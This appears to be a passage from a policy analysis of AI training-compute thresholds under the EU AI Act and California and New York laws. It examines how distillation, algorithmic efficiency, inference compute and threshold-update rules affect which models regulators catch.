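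For a covered model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 was close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26, it was less than a fifth of the EU threshold, so the bill would have covered much smaller modifications of the largest models. An earlier draft also covered any model trained with enough compute to perform similarly to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have covered expanded models, but the final version dropped it.

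SB 53, the law California did adopt, counts the compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Read literally, it does not require the earlier model to be the developer's own, so a company that added 0.29T to someone else's 0.9T model would have one of 1.19T. A small company that lightly fine-tuned a 1.2T model would also be over the threshold. The phrase "other material" suggests that trivial fine-tuning does not count, but the definition sets no cutoff.

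The table applies each rule to the two main cases, with T as the threshold in force under that rule.

| Rule | Developer adds 0.6T to its own 0.9T model | Independent company adds 0.29T to the 0.9T model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 1.5T | 1.19T, but probably no one has to notify |
| 2023 US executive order | 0.9T or 1.5T | 0.9T or 1.19T |
| SB 1047, as Pistillo and Villalobos read it | 0.9T | 0.9T |
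| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% proposal | 1.5T | 1.19T |
| SB 53, read literally | 1.5T | 1.19T |

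## Distillation and synthetic data from a larger model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, without reusing the teacher's weights. The student can reach a level of ability that would otherwise take it much more compute. In the EU, a provider that reuses a model's weights must count the compute used to train them, but the European Commission's guidelines leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total.

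### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.07 and "Melbourne" 0.02. In ordinary training, a new model would learn from this text only that the next token was "Canberra". A student model trained to match a larger teacher model's probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "Tuesday" is not, so it learns more from each token.

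Distillation on the teacher's probabilities takes four steps:

1. The teacher processes a text and, at each position, gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on.
2. The student processes the same text and gives them its own probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on.
3. The computer measures the gap, usually as Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero only if the two sets are identical.
4. The computer adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the gap.

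The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities for this, and normally both models must share a vocabulary, so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or one with open weights.

Distillation on written outputs, also called training on synthetic data from a stronger model, needs only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest in the ordinary way. The teacher can be a commercial model accessed through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model.

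The student needs less compute because it benefits from the compute already used to train the teacher. It can learn directly from the teacher's successful attempts at a problem, without the failed attempts that also use compute in reinforcement learning. The teacher's text is also cleaner than most web text, and the student's developer can request examples of exactly the tasks it cares about.

### What transfers and what does not

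In 2025 DeepSeek's researchers trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by the reasoning model R1. For comparison, they trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning instead of these examples. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a mathematics competition, on hard science questions and in a programming test.

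| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The larger student came within ten points of R1 on every test. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and each training pass over them with the larger student took about 8 × 10^20. Each figure is less than 0.01% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

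Distillation avoided the compute-intensive reinforcement learning, but the student's pre-training used about as much compute as the teacher's. The student's base model had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 · P · D formula. R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the active parameters.

Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well than a way of working through problems. In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the results close to ChatGPT, but the models had learned its style more than its knowledge and had barely improved on tasks that the answers did not cover. This is probably because a modest set of answers can contain only a small part of what the teacher learned from trillions of tokens, and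 a small student can store less of it.

### The estimate of a tenfold saving

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can save up to about ten times the compute. For language models, they cite Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, whose developers distilled it from a Llama model with 50 times less compute. They also cite two forms of reinforcement learning in which a new agent learns from a trained one. In "kickstarting", the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch, and then surpassed it. In "reincarnation", the saving was 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

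A tenfold saving is better read as an upper limit than as typical. Several of the language-model figures compare the student's size or compute with the teacher's without showing that the student is as capable. A student that uses a tenth of the compute but scores noticeably lower does not show a tenfold saving at equal capability. The results for agents do make the comparison at equal performance, but they come from a different kind of training.

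Pistillo and Villalobos also plot one experiment that compares language models trained with and without a teacher. The best distilled models needed 60% less compute to reach the same performance. With that saving, the developer in the running example could still match a 1.5T run using 0.6T, leaving room below the threshold for the compute that generates the teacher's answers.

### A project of 10.9T with a counted total of 0.9T

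Suppose that T is 10^25 FLOP and the developer trains a teacher with 10T. The teacher has 10^12 active parameters, and generating a token takes about two operations for each of them. It writes 5 × 10^11 tokens for the student:

2 · P · D = 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^11 = 10^24 FLOP, or 0.1T

The student then trains with 0.8T. The table follows the European Commission's counting rules, which exclude the training of a "parent" model such as this teacher.

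| Activity | Compute used | Counted for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10T | 0 |
| Generating the tokens | 0.1T | 0.1T if private, 0 if public |
| Training the student | 0.8T | 0.8T |
| Total | 10.9T | 0.9T or 0.8T |

The student is below the threshold even if the developer keeps the data private. At the 60% saving, a student trained with 0.8T would match a model trained ordinarily with 2T, and at the tenfold saving it would match one trained with 8T. Both estimates extrapolate from results on much smaller models.

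Counting the compute used to generate private data does limit how much the teacher can write. After training the student, the developer has 0.2T left, enough for 10^12 tokens, including rejected ones. Distillation on the teacher's probabilities could reach this limit quickly. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens uses 0.8T, and having the teacher process those tokens too would add about 2.7T. The Commission does not discuss this case, but its general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the exemption covers only the parent's training. To stay below T, a developer would have to use the teacher's probabilities on only a small part of the data, or train on its written outputs instead.

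The exemption also treats several small models unevenly. A developer that merges the weights of three models, each trained with 0.5T, has to count 1.5T. If it instead trains a fourth model with 0.8T on the three models' outputs, it counts only 0.8T plus the compute used to generate those outputs, although the project uses more compute in total than the merger. No model in the project exceeds the threshold, so the developer doesn't need a large teacher.

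Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the Commission's guidelines, concluded that the AI Act did not address this kind of reuse. The Commission has since addressed it, and decided in the developer's favour on the largest item by exempting the compute used to train the parent model. It gives no reason for this exemption.

### Whether the teacher and student are one model

The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. A regulator could therefore argue that the student is a later version of the teacher. The student would then count as part of a model with 10T of training compute, and the provider would have to meet the systemic-risk duties for it.

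The guidelines make this argument difficult for a student trained from scratch, because the lifecycle covers development "downstream" of a large pre-training run and such a student has one of its own. Clifford Chance also sees the large pre-training run as the central concept in the Commission's approach to an original provider's later changes. If a student instead starts from part of the teacher's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts, whether or not the developer calls the process distillation.

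The European Commission's exemption leaves out the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This phrase seems meant for a model that learns from its own outputs or from an earlier version of itself. Treating the teacher and student as one model would therefore not be enough to add 10T to the student's count.

The broad notion of a model could still affect classification. A model that has passed the threshold carries systemic-risk duties throughout its lifecycle, so if a student counted as a later stage of its teacher, it would carry them too, and the Commission would not need to recalculate anything. The student's status would then depend on where one lifecycle ends and the next begins, which the Commission says is hard to determine when developers distil their models.

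### A teacher that stays inside the company

If the developer also sells the teacher in the EU, it has to notify the Commission of a 10T model and meet the duties for it. It will already have hired evaluators and set up incident reporting, so keeping the student out of scope saves comparatively little. Distillation is more useful for avoidance if the developer never releases the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito" and point out that whether this route works depends on how carefully regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that companies use only internally.

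At the $2 hourly rental price used earlier, training the teacher costs about $112 million. A developer would not spend that much just to avoid the duties on a 1.5T model that costs $17 million to train. It would need another reason to train the teacher, such as internal research or a planned release that it later cancelled.

Under the EU AI Act, providers' duties apply to models they place on the market. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market. A company that uses its model in a process essential to a product or service for third parties therefore cannot claim exemption on the grounds that it never released the model.

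Teaching a student that the company sells looks like such a process. The developer might argue that the teacher's tokens were not essential, because the teacher generated only about 4% as many tokens as a 100-billion-parameter student would train on. That would contradict the developer's own plan, because without the teacher it would have an ordinary 0.8T model that lacked the capability it wanted. Internal documents comparing students trained with and without the teacher's data could show whether the data was essential.

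The developer has a better argument in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Generating data for a successor is part of development in the ordinary sense. But the exclusion covers only work done "before" a model reaches the market, so it no longer applies if the internal use itself counts as placing the teacher on the market. Neither text mentions a teacher used only to train another model.

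According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This favours the regulator, because a 10T teacher is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer could reply that a model must meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model before the question of systemic risk arises. On balance, the Commission has a good case that the Act covers the teacher in this example if the student reaches the EU market, but no court has ruled on it.

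Winning that case would leave the student's total at 0.9T, below the threshold. The developer would have to notify the Commission about the teacher, assess the teacher's risks and protect it against theft. The Commission would then know where the student came from and could consider designating it.

### Proposals to count the teacher

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including the cost of training a teacher model, because developers will move compute into any activities the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned.

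DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's pre-trained weights, so V3 must have learned from an earlier model in the R1 series. Adding the released R1's full compute to V3's would therefore count the same pre-training twice. The example still shows how easily a figure for the final training run can be mistaken for the whole project's total.

Casper and colleagues would count 10.9T for the worked example. They would exempt open models and datasets that the developer gets free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them and partly because everyone has access to them. They suggest that the exemption not cover anything the same developer released openly in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish its teacher, or a half-finished base model, and then use it without counting its compute. Companies that formally work together would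 count as one developer.

If the developer distilled its 10T teacher into a student that took only 0.01T to train, counting the teacher's compute in full would give the student a total above 10T. The same would be true of every other small model distilled from that teacher. Many developers sell small, cheap versions of their best model, and regulators would have to examine each one or find a way to ignore most of them. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of regulating developers or whole families of models instead, but leave the details open.

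Pistillo and Villalobos propose two other remedies. The first would cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, so it has the same problem with small students. The second would divide the threshold by the expected saving, lowering it for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. This would easily cover the 0.9T student. Like their lower threshold for expanded models, it would also cover weak models, because most students save less than the tenfold estimate.

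The second remedy also needs a definition of a distilled model. If training on a few thousand examples from a stronger model were enough to count as distillation, the lower threshold would apply to a large share of new models, because developers use synthetic data widely. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24, which they considered manageable. They also warned that the number could grow quickly because distillation takes few resources, and noted that six people had developed Orca.

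### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature wrote a version of the first remedy into the RAISE Act. The bill it passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or one made by distilling such a model with more than $5 million of compute. The $5 million minimum excluded the smallest students. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. With T at 10^26, the student in the worked example would cost about $90 million to train and would be covered.

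The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", but it did not say how close the capabilities had to be. A developer could therefore have argued that its student fell outside the definition because it was clearly weaker than the teacher, as students usually are. The larger student in DeepSeek's experiment was nine points behind R1 on science questions. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer could have distilled a rival's model for $20 million without being subject to them.

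Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has no distillation clause. It counts compute from a model's original training run and later modifications, and a student model trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher. The distillation clause in the June 2025 wording may therefore not be in the law that takes effect in January, depending on the amended definition.

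### Learning from a rival's model

A developer that cannot afford to train a 10T teacher can use someone else's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. These disputes concern terms of service, security and competition with China, and have little to do with compute thresholds.

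If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 10^12 active parameters, generating the 16 million exchanges would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. The Commission would want the student's developer to count that compute because the answers are private, but it would rarely change whether the student crosses the threshold. Almost all the compute behind the answers went into training the teacher, which the Commission exempts regardless of who owns the teacher.

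Casper and colleagues would count the training of a developer's own teacher model and the queries that the developer buys, but apparently not the training of a teacher that an unrelated company built. The first remedy proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos would cover both kinds of teacher, but the regulator would have to prove which model had taught the student, and a developer that used fraudulent accounts would have a strong reason to deny the connection.

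### Whether anyone can track synthetic data

A company that generates synthetic data with its own teacher model can track it, because the company has to allocate chips to the job and can record how many tokens they produce. The usual objection to counting synthetic data, that nobody can track it, is fair for text collected from the web, and both the Commission and Casper and colleagues make exemptions for open data partly for that reason.

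Data from a commercial API is an intermediate case. The seller bills by the token, so the buyer knows exactly how much text it received but not the size of the model that produced it. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from context and market prices. At $10 per million, the 5 × 10^11 tokens in the worked example would cost $5 million. If the seller had spent all of that on chips at $2 an hour and 50% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 0.45T of operations, more than four times the 0.1T that the formula gives.

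The student's total would then be 1.25T instead of 0.9T. The price-based figure is almost certainly too high, since the price also covers the seller's margin and the cost of training. But a buyer that did not know the teacher's size would have to use its best judgement to choose between this high estimate, which would oblige it to notify the Commission, and one based on a guess at the teacher's parameter count, which might not.

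The Commission may be able to identify the teacher even when the compute is uncertain. Its template for the public summary of training content has a section on synthetic data where providers name the models that generated it. A provider that completed this section honestly would disclose an unreleased teacher, even if the student's total compute gave the Commission no reason to investigate.

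## Algorithmic efficiency and computing at the time of use

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that went into another model. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer total operations, through better architectures, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A fixed threshold does not adjust for this progress, so the most capable model that can be trained below the threshold improves every year.

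### How fast efficiency improves

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to analyse 231 of them, covering 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens. They then let each parameter and token count for more in later years, and fitted the rate of that increase to the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of about 2.8 times a year, which other researchers usually round to 3.

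That estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, and related it to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

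The result depends heavily on k. If more compute adds little capability, more of the models' progress must come from better methods. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This "catch-up" progress is closer to what a regulator needs to know. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold per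 year on the median line and about 60-fold per year in a weighted average of the lines.

Each line is based on only a few models, and individual results range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. A commenter on the post argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the figures. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Scher does not rely on the headline figure, and expects progress of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

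Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains and puts the gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from better data, including synthetic data and distillation, and that estimates of a student model's training compute usually leave out its teacher's. Some of the recorded gain therefore comes from omitting teacher compute, which the Commission's exemption for parent models also allows.

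Progress may also be less steady than an annual rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer used in today's language models, and most of the rest to a better balance between parameters and data. In its experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern continued to 10^25 FLOP, efficiency gains would be larger near the legal thresholds than in small experiments, but no experiment in the study used more than about 10^18 FLOP.

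### How long a 1.5T capability stays out of reach

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that now takes 1.5T will take T after

12 · ln(1.5) / ln(r) months

The table applies this to the main estimates, and adds a capability that now takes 10T.

| Annual fall in compute | Source | From 1.5T to T | From 10T to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.4 months | 25 months |
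| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.7 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.1 months | 12 months |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1.8 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 1.2 months | 7 months |

These are averages for a developer that keeps up with the best methods. A slower developer would wait longer, and one that benefits from a sudden advance might not wait at all. The rates differ by a factor of 20, but even at the slowest, the developer in the running example could train its model below the threshold within five months.

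These gains are ordinary efficiency, as with GPT-5, so a developer that benefits from them is not gaming the threshold. Postponing a 1.5T run for a few months to bring it below T would be avoidance, but outsiders could hardly distinguish that from an ordinary delay. The delay also sets the developer back, because competitors use the same months to train better models.

As with avoidance, the regulator receives no notification of a model whose capabilities would have required training compute above the threshold a few months earlier. Stricter counting cannot solve this, since the developer has left nothing out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, reached the top score level in Scher's analysis with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

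Falling prices make such models available to more developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with a threefold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of the EU's 1.5T capability from $17 million to about $4.4 million in a year. The paper concludes that anyone trying to detect training up to a given capability has to monitor more and more compute, or monitor a lot from the beginning.

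### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it use more computation when it responds. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or it can write many answers and a program can pick the best, which is called best-of-n sampling.

Pistillo and Villalobos treat a certain amount of inference compute as normal for a model of a given size. The compute for each generated token depends on the model's size, so it too grows roughly with the square root of training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it is about 10^11 FLOP. Drawing on an Epoch AI analysis from 2023, they give two exchange rates for going above the normal level:

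- In general, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute lets a developer use about 100 times less training compute for the same performance. Beyond that, more inference adds little.
- In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

The developer in the running example needs only a small part of this. If it trains its 100-billion-parameter model with 0.9T instead of a 129-billion-parameter model with 1.5T, it has to make up a factor of about 1.7 in training compute. If 1,000 times the inference compute can replace 100 times the training compute, and the trade-off is constant on a logarithmic scale, a crude interpolation suggests that roughly doubling the compute per answer is enough. A developer that generates two answers also needs a way to tell which is better, which is much easier for a computer program,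 because it can be run, than for an essay.

The smaller model, doing double the work, would use about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for every token it generates, compared with about 2.6 × 10^11 for the larger one. The developer would save 6 × 10^24 FLOP in training, but the extra compute would cancel that saving after about 42 trillion tokens. A service that generated 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in 14 months, and from then on staying below the threshold would use more compute overall than crossing it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the method may be uneconomic for this reason.

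Cost is less of an obstacle for someone who needs only a few very valuable answers, perhaps an attacker looking for a way into a particular network. In the late-2025 discussion under Scher's post, the same commenter accepted that if the tasks models do today were catastrophically dangerous, their inference cost would be too small to matter. But the commenter thought models were still far from that point, so the cost of ordinary useful work was a better guide for now. The argument for ignoring inference weakens as models become more dangerous.

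### What reasoning models change

Best-of-n sampling runs a model several times and selects the best answer, whereas reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to use additional compute productively. Based on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. On those tests, at least, a reasoning model trained with a little over T could match an ordinary model trained with 10T.

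It is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from the additional training and how much from the longer answers. Both contributed to the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-high. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its extended reasoning on or off. It scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without, and its training compute was the same in both cases.

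Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. In its essay with the Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with access to tools than without it. Epoch AI also mentions Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to external tools and databases and makes them much better at programming.

### Why no threshold counts inference

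Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the revoked US executive order, the EU AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 all leave out inference compute. SB 53, which California adopted, lists only compute from the original training run and later modifications of the model.

The EU counts the operations used to generate samples during training, even samples that the developer discards. It doesn't count the same kind of operations when the developer has the finished model write 100 answers to a customer's question and shows the customer the best one.

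Erben and colleagues defend this boundary by arguing that the companies and people who use a model decide how much inference it runs, so inference falls outside thresholds aimed at the model's developer. That is a good reason when the developer releases the model's weights and has no further control over it. It is weaker when the same company trains the model and runs the service, because that company designs the reasoning process and usually sets its maximum length.

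Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal inference compute would then count as 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. In their own example, inference compute rises from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, a factor of 10,000, but they apply the exchange rate for a factor of 1,000.

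A total calculated this way would depend on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who asks for a quick answer and above it for one who asks for a thousand attempts. A regulator could avoid this by assuming the most inference compute that anyone might plausibly use, but for mathematics and coding the rule could then cover models trained with 10^22 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and more above 10^22, and conceded that such a rule would be difficult to enforce.

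### Whether to lower or raise the threshold

Because efficiency keeps improving, the regulator has to keep lowering a threshold for it to catch the same capabilities. To catch only the most advanced models, the regulator has to raise it as training runs grow. The table shows the position after two years for a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that efficiency improves threefold a year and that the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the usual estimate.

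| Policy | Threshold after two years | Compute that a model at the threshold would have needed two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it in step with efficiency | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Leave it alone | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Raise it in step with the largest runs | 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

Even a regulator that does nothing is in effect raising its threshold ninefold, measured in capability.

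The main argument for lowering the threshold is that training a model more efficiently does not make it safer. If a model's ability to break into computer networks justified evaluations and incident reports in 2024, the same ability presumably justifies them in 2026, unless defences have improved. Erben and colleagues expect some adaptation. A capability may become less risky as society learns to cope with it or uses other AI models for protection, which is a reason to let the threshold rise.

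Their more practical argument is about the regulator's workload. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues projected the number for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, with confidence intervals that ran from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. That range is too wide to predict how many models there would be, but it shows that the Commission could not plan its staffing around a fixed threshold. In April 2026 journalists were still reporting that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which suggests that the highest projections were much too high. Lowering the threshold would also add older models unless the rule had a cut-off date.

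Erben and colleagues therefore propose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the EU. The Commission would use its power to designate dangerous models below that line, and the threshold would be lowered only as a last resort. This approach assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, which they call highly uncertain. The assumption holds if efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixfold or tenfold, as Epoch AI researchers have since estimated. At those rates, a threshold of 10^26 would still pick out the largest training runs, but models below it would catch up with the largest models sooner, and the Commission would have to designate more of the models below the threshold.

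Raising the threshold would also reduce gaming. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the 1.5T run would become a run of 0.15T, and its developer would have no reason to change anything. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would still have a reason to avoid the threshold, but a weaker one, since compliance takes a much smaller share of the cost of a run that size. But regulators would not learn about models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP unless they looked for them.

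### How updates can themselves be gamed

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep a threshold up to date, and warn that developers could exploit each of them.

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at one tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then rise automatically as training runs grow, but a leading laboratory could influence it by choosing when to disclose the size of a run. Announcing a run of 10^27 FLOP would put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and exempt every developer whose training runs use less than that.

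Regular reviews give developers time to plan, but also let them time training runs around expected changes to the threshold. If developers expect the Commission to raise the threshold in January, one with a 1.5T run ready in October could hold it back until the new figure applies. If the review slipped by six months, to July, waiting would still help, because at a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same capability would by then take only about 0.66T. If developers expected the threshold to fall, they would instead have an incentive to finish their models early and argue that the new figure should not apply to them.

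Continuous assessment by an expert body gives developers no fixed date to plan around, and the experts could react quickly to a sudden advance. But developers would find it harder to know which rules would apply to a model that takes months to train, and they could still try to influence the experts by disclosing capabilities selectively. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this option in the body of their study, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. The two options could be combined by having a permanent staff follow the evidence and publish the range in which it expects the threshold to move. This would give developers some warning, and a range is harder to plan around than a date.

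### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker's 2024 paper remains the best-known case against compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues summarise her objections and answer them:

- Small models often outperform larger ones, so compute predicts capability poorly. They reply that the threshold only has to find the most advanced models, and that the Commission can designate smaller ones.
- Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. They agree that regulators should explain their figures, and offer their own rule, which is to choose whatever figure catches the ten or twenty most advanced models.
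- Training compute ignores data quality and better optimisation. They reply that regulators should take such improvements into account when they adjust the threshold.
- A fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete. They reply that regulators should keep assessing it.

These replies are reasonable, but most of them require the regulator to do something that a simple number was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply on data quality is also hard to reconcile with the proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26, since accounting for efficiency gains would mean lowering it. The proposal makes sense only if the threshold is meant to identify frontier models, in which case efficiency gains hardly matter.

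The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that a compute threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Efficiency research makes this easier. The reply that a threshold only needs to identify frontier models does not resolve the problem when a developer's model is close to the frontier and just below the threshold.

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers partly accept the reply. They agree that compute could be used to decide which models deserve scrutiny even if it does not predict their capabilities precisely. But they doubt whether it will remain useful for that purpose as the compute that developers count becomes a smaller part of what makes models capable. They write that policymakers could update the threshold from time to time if pre-training algorithms were the only thing improving, but that updates alone are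 unlikely to be enough because developers are also changing how they train and use models.

### Who can change the figures

Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and indicators, in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act. The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so advances in those models are a reason to raise it.

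The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since August 2024, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at that time takes about 10^24 in October 2026. At sixfold a year, it takes about 2 × 10^23.

California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold from January 2027. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as that of a frontier model, and leaves any change to the legislature. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have kept up with efficiency gains without updates. That test would have required developers to predict performance before training, and the final version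 dropped it.

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations comes from the executive order of October 2023, and California adopted it unchanged in September 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer in September 2025 could have matched a 10^26 run from October 2023 with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

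## Training abroad or across many sites

A developer could leave its 1.5T run unchanged but move it to a country without a compute threshold, or spread it across several distant sites. The developer would escape the duties only if the law no longer applied to the model or the regulator could not find the undeclared run.

### What connects a model to the law

A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has a provider's duties under the EU AI Act, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's examples include an API, a public download, a cloud service, a copy installed on a customer's own machines and a chatbot in an app store. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing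 a model on the market. Open-source providers are exempt from this only if their model has no systemic risk, so the provider of a 1.5T model would need a representative.

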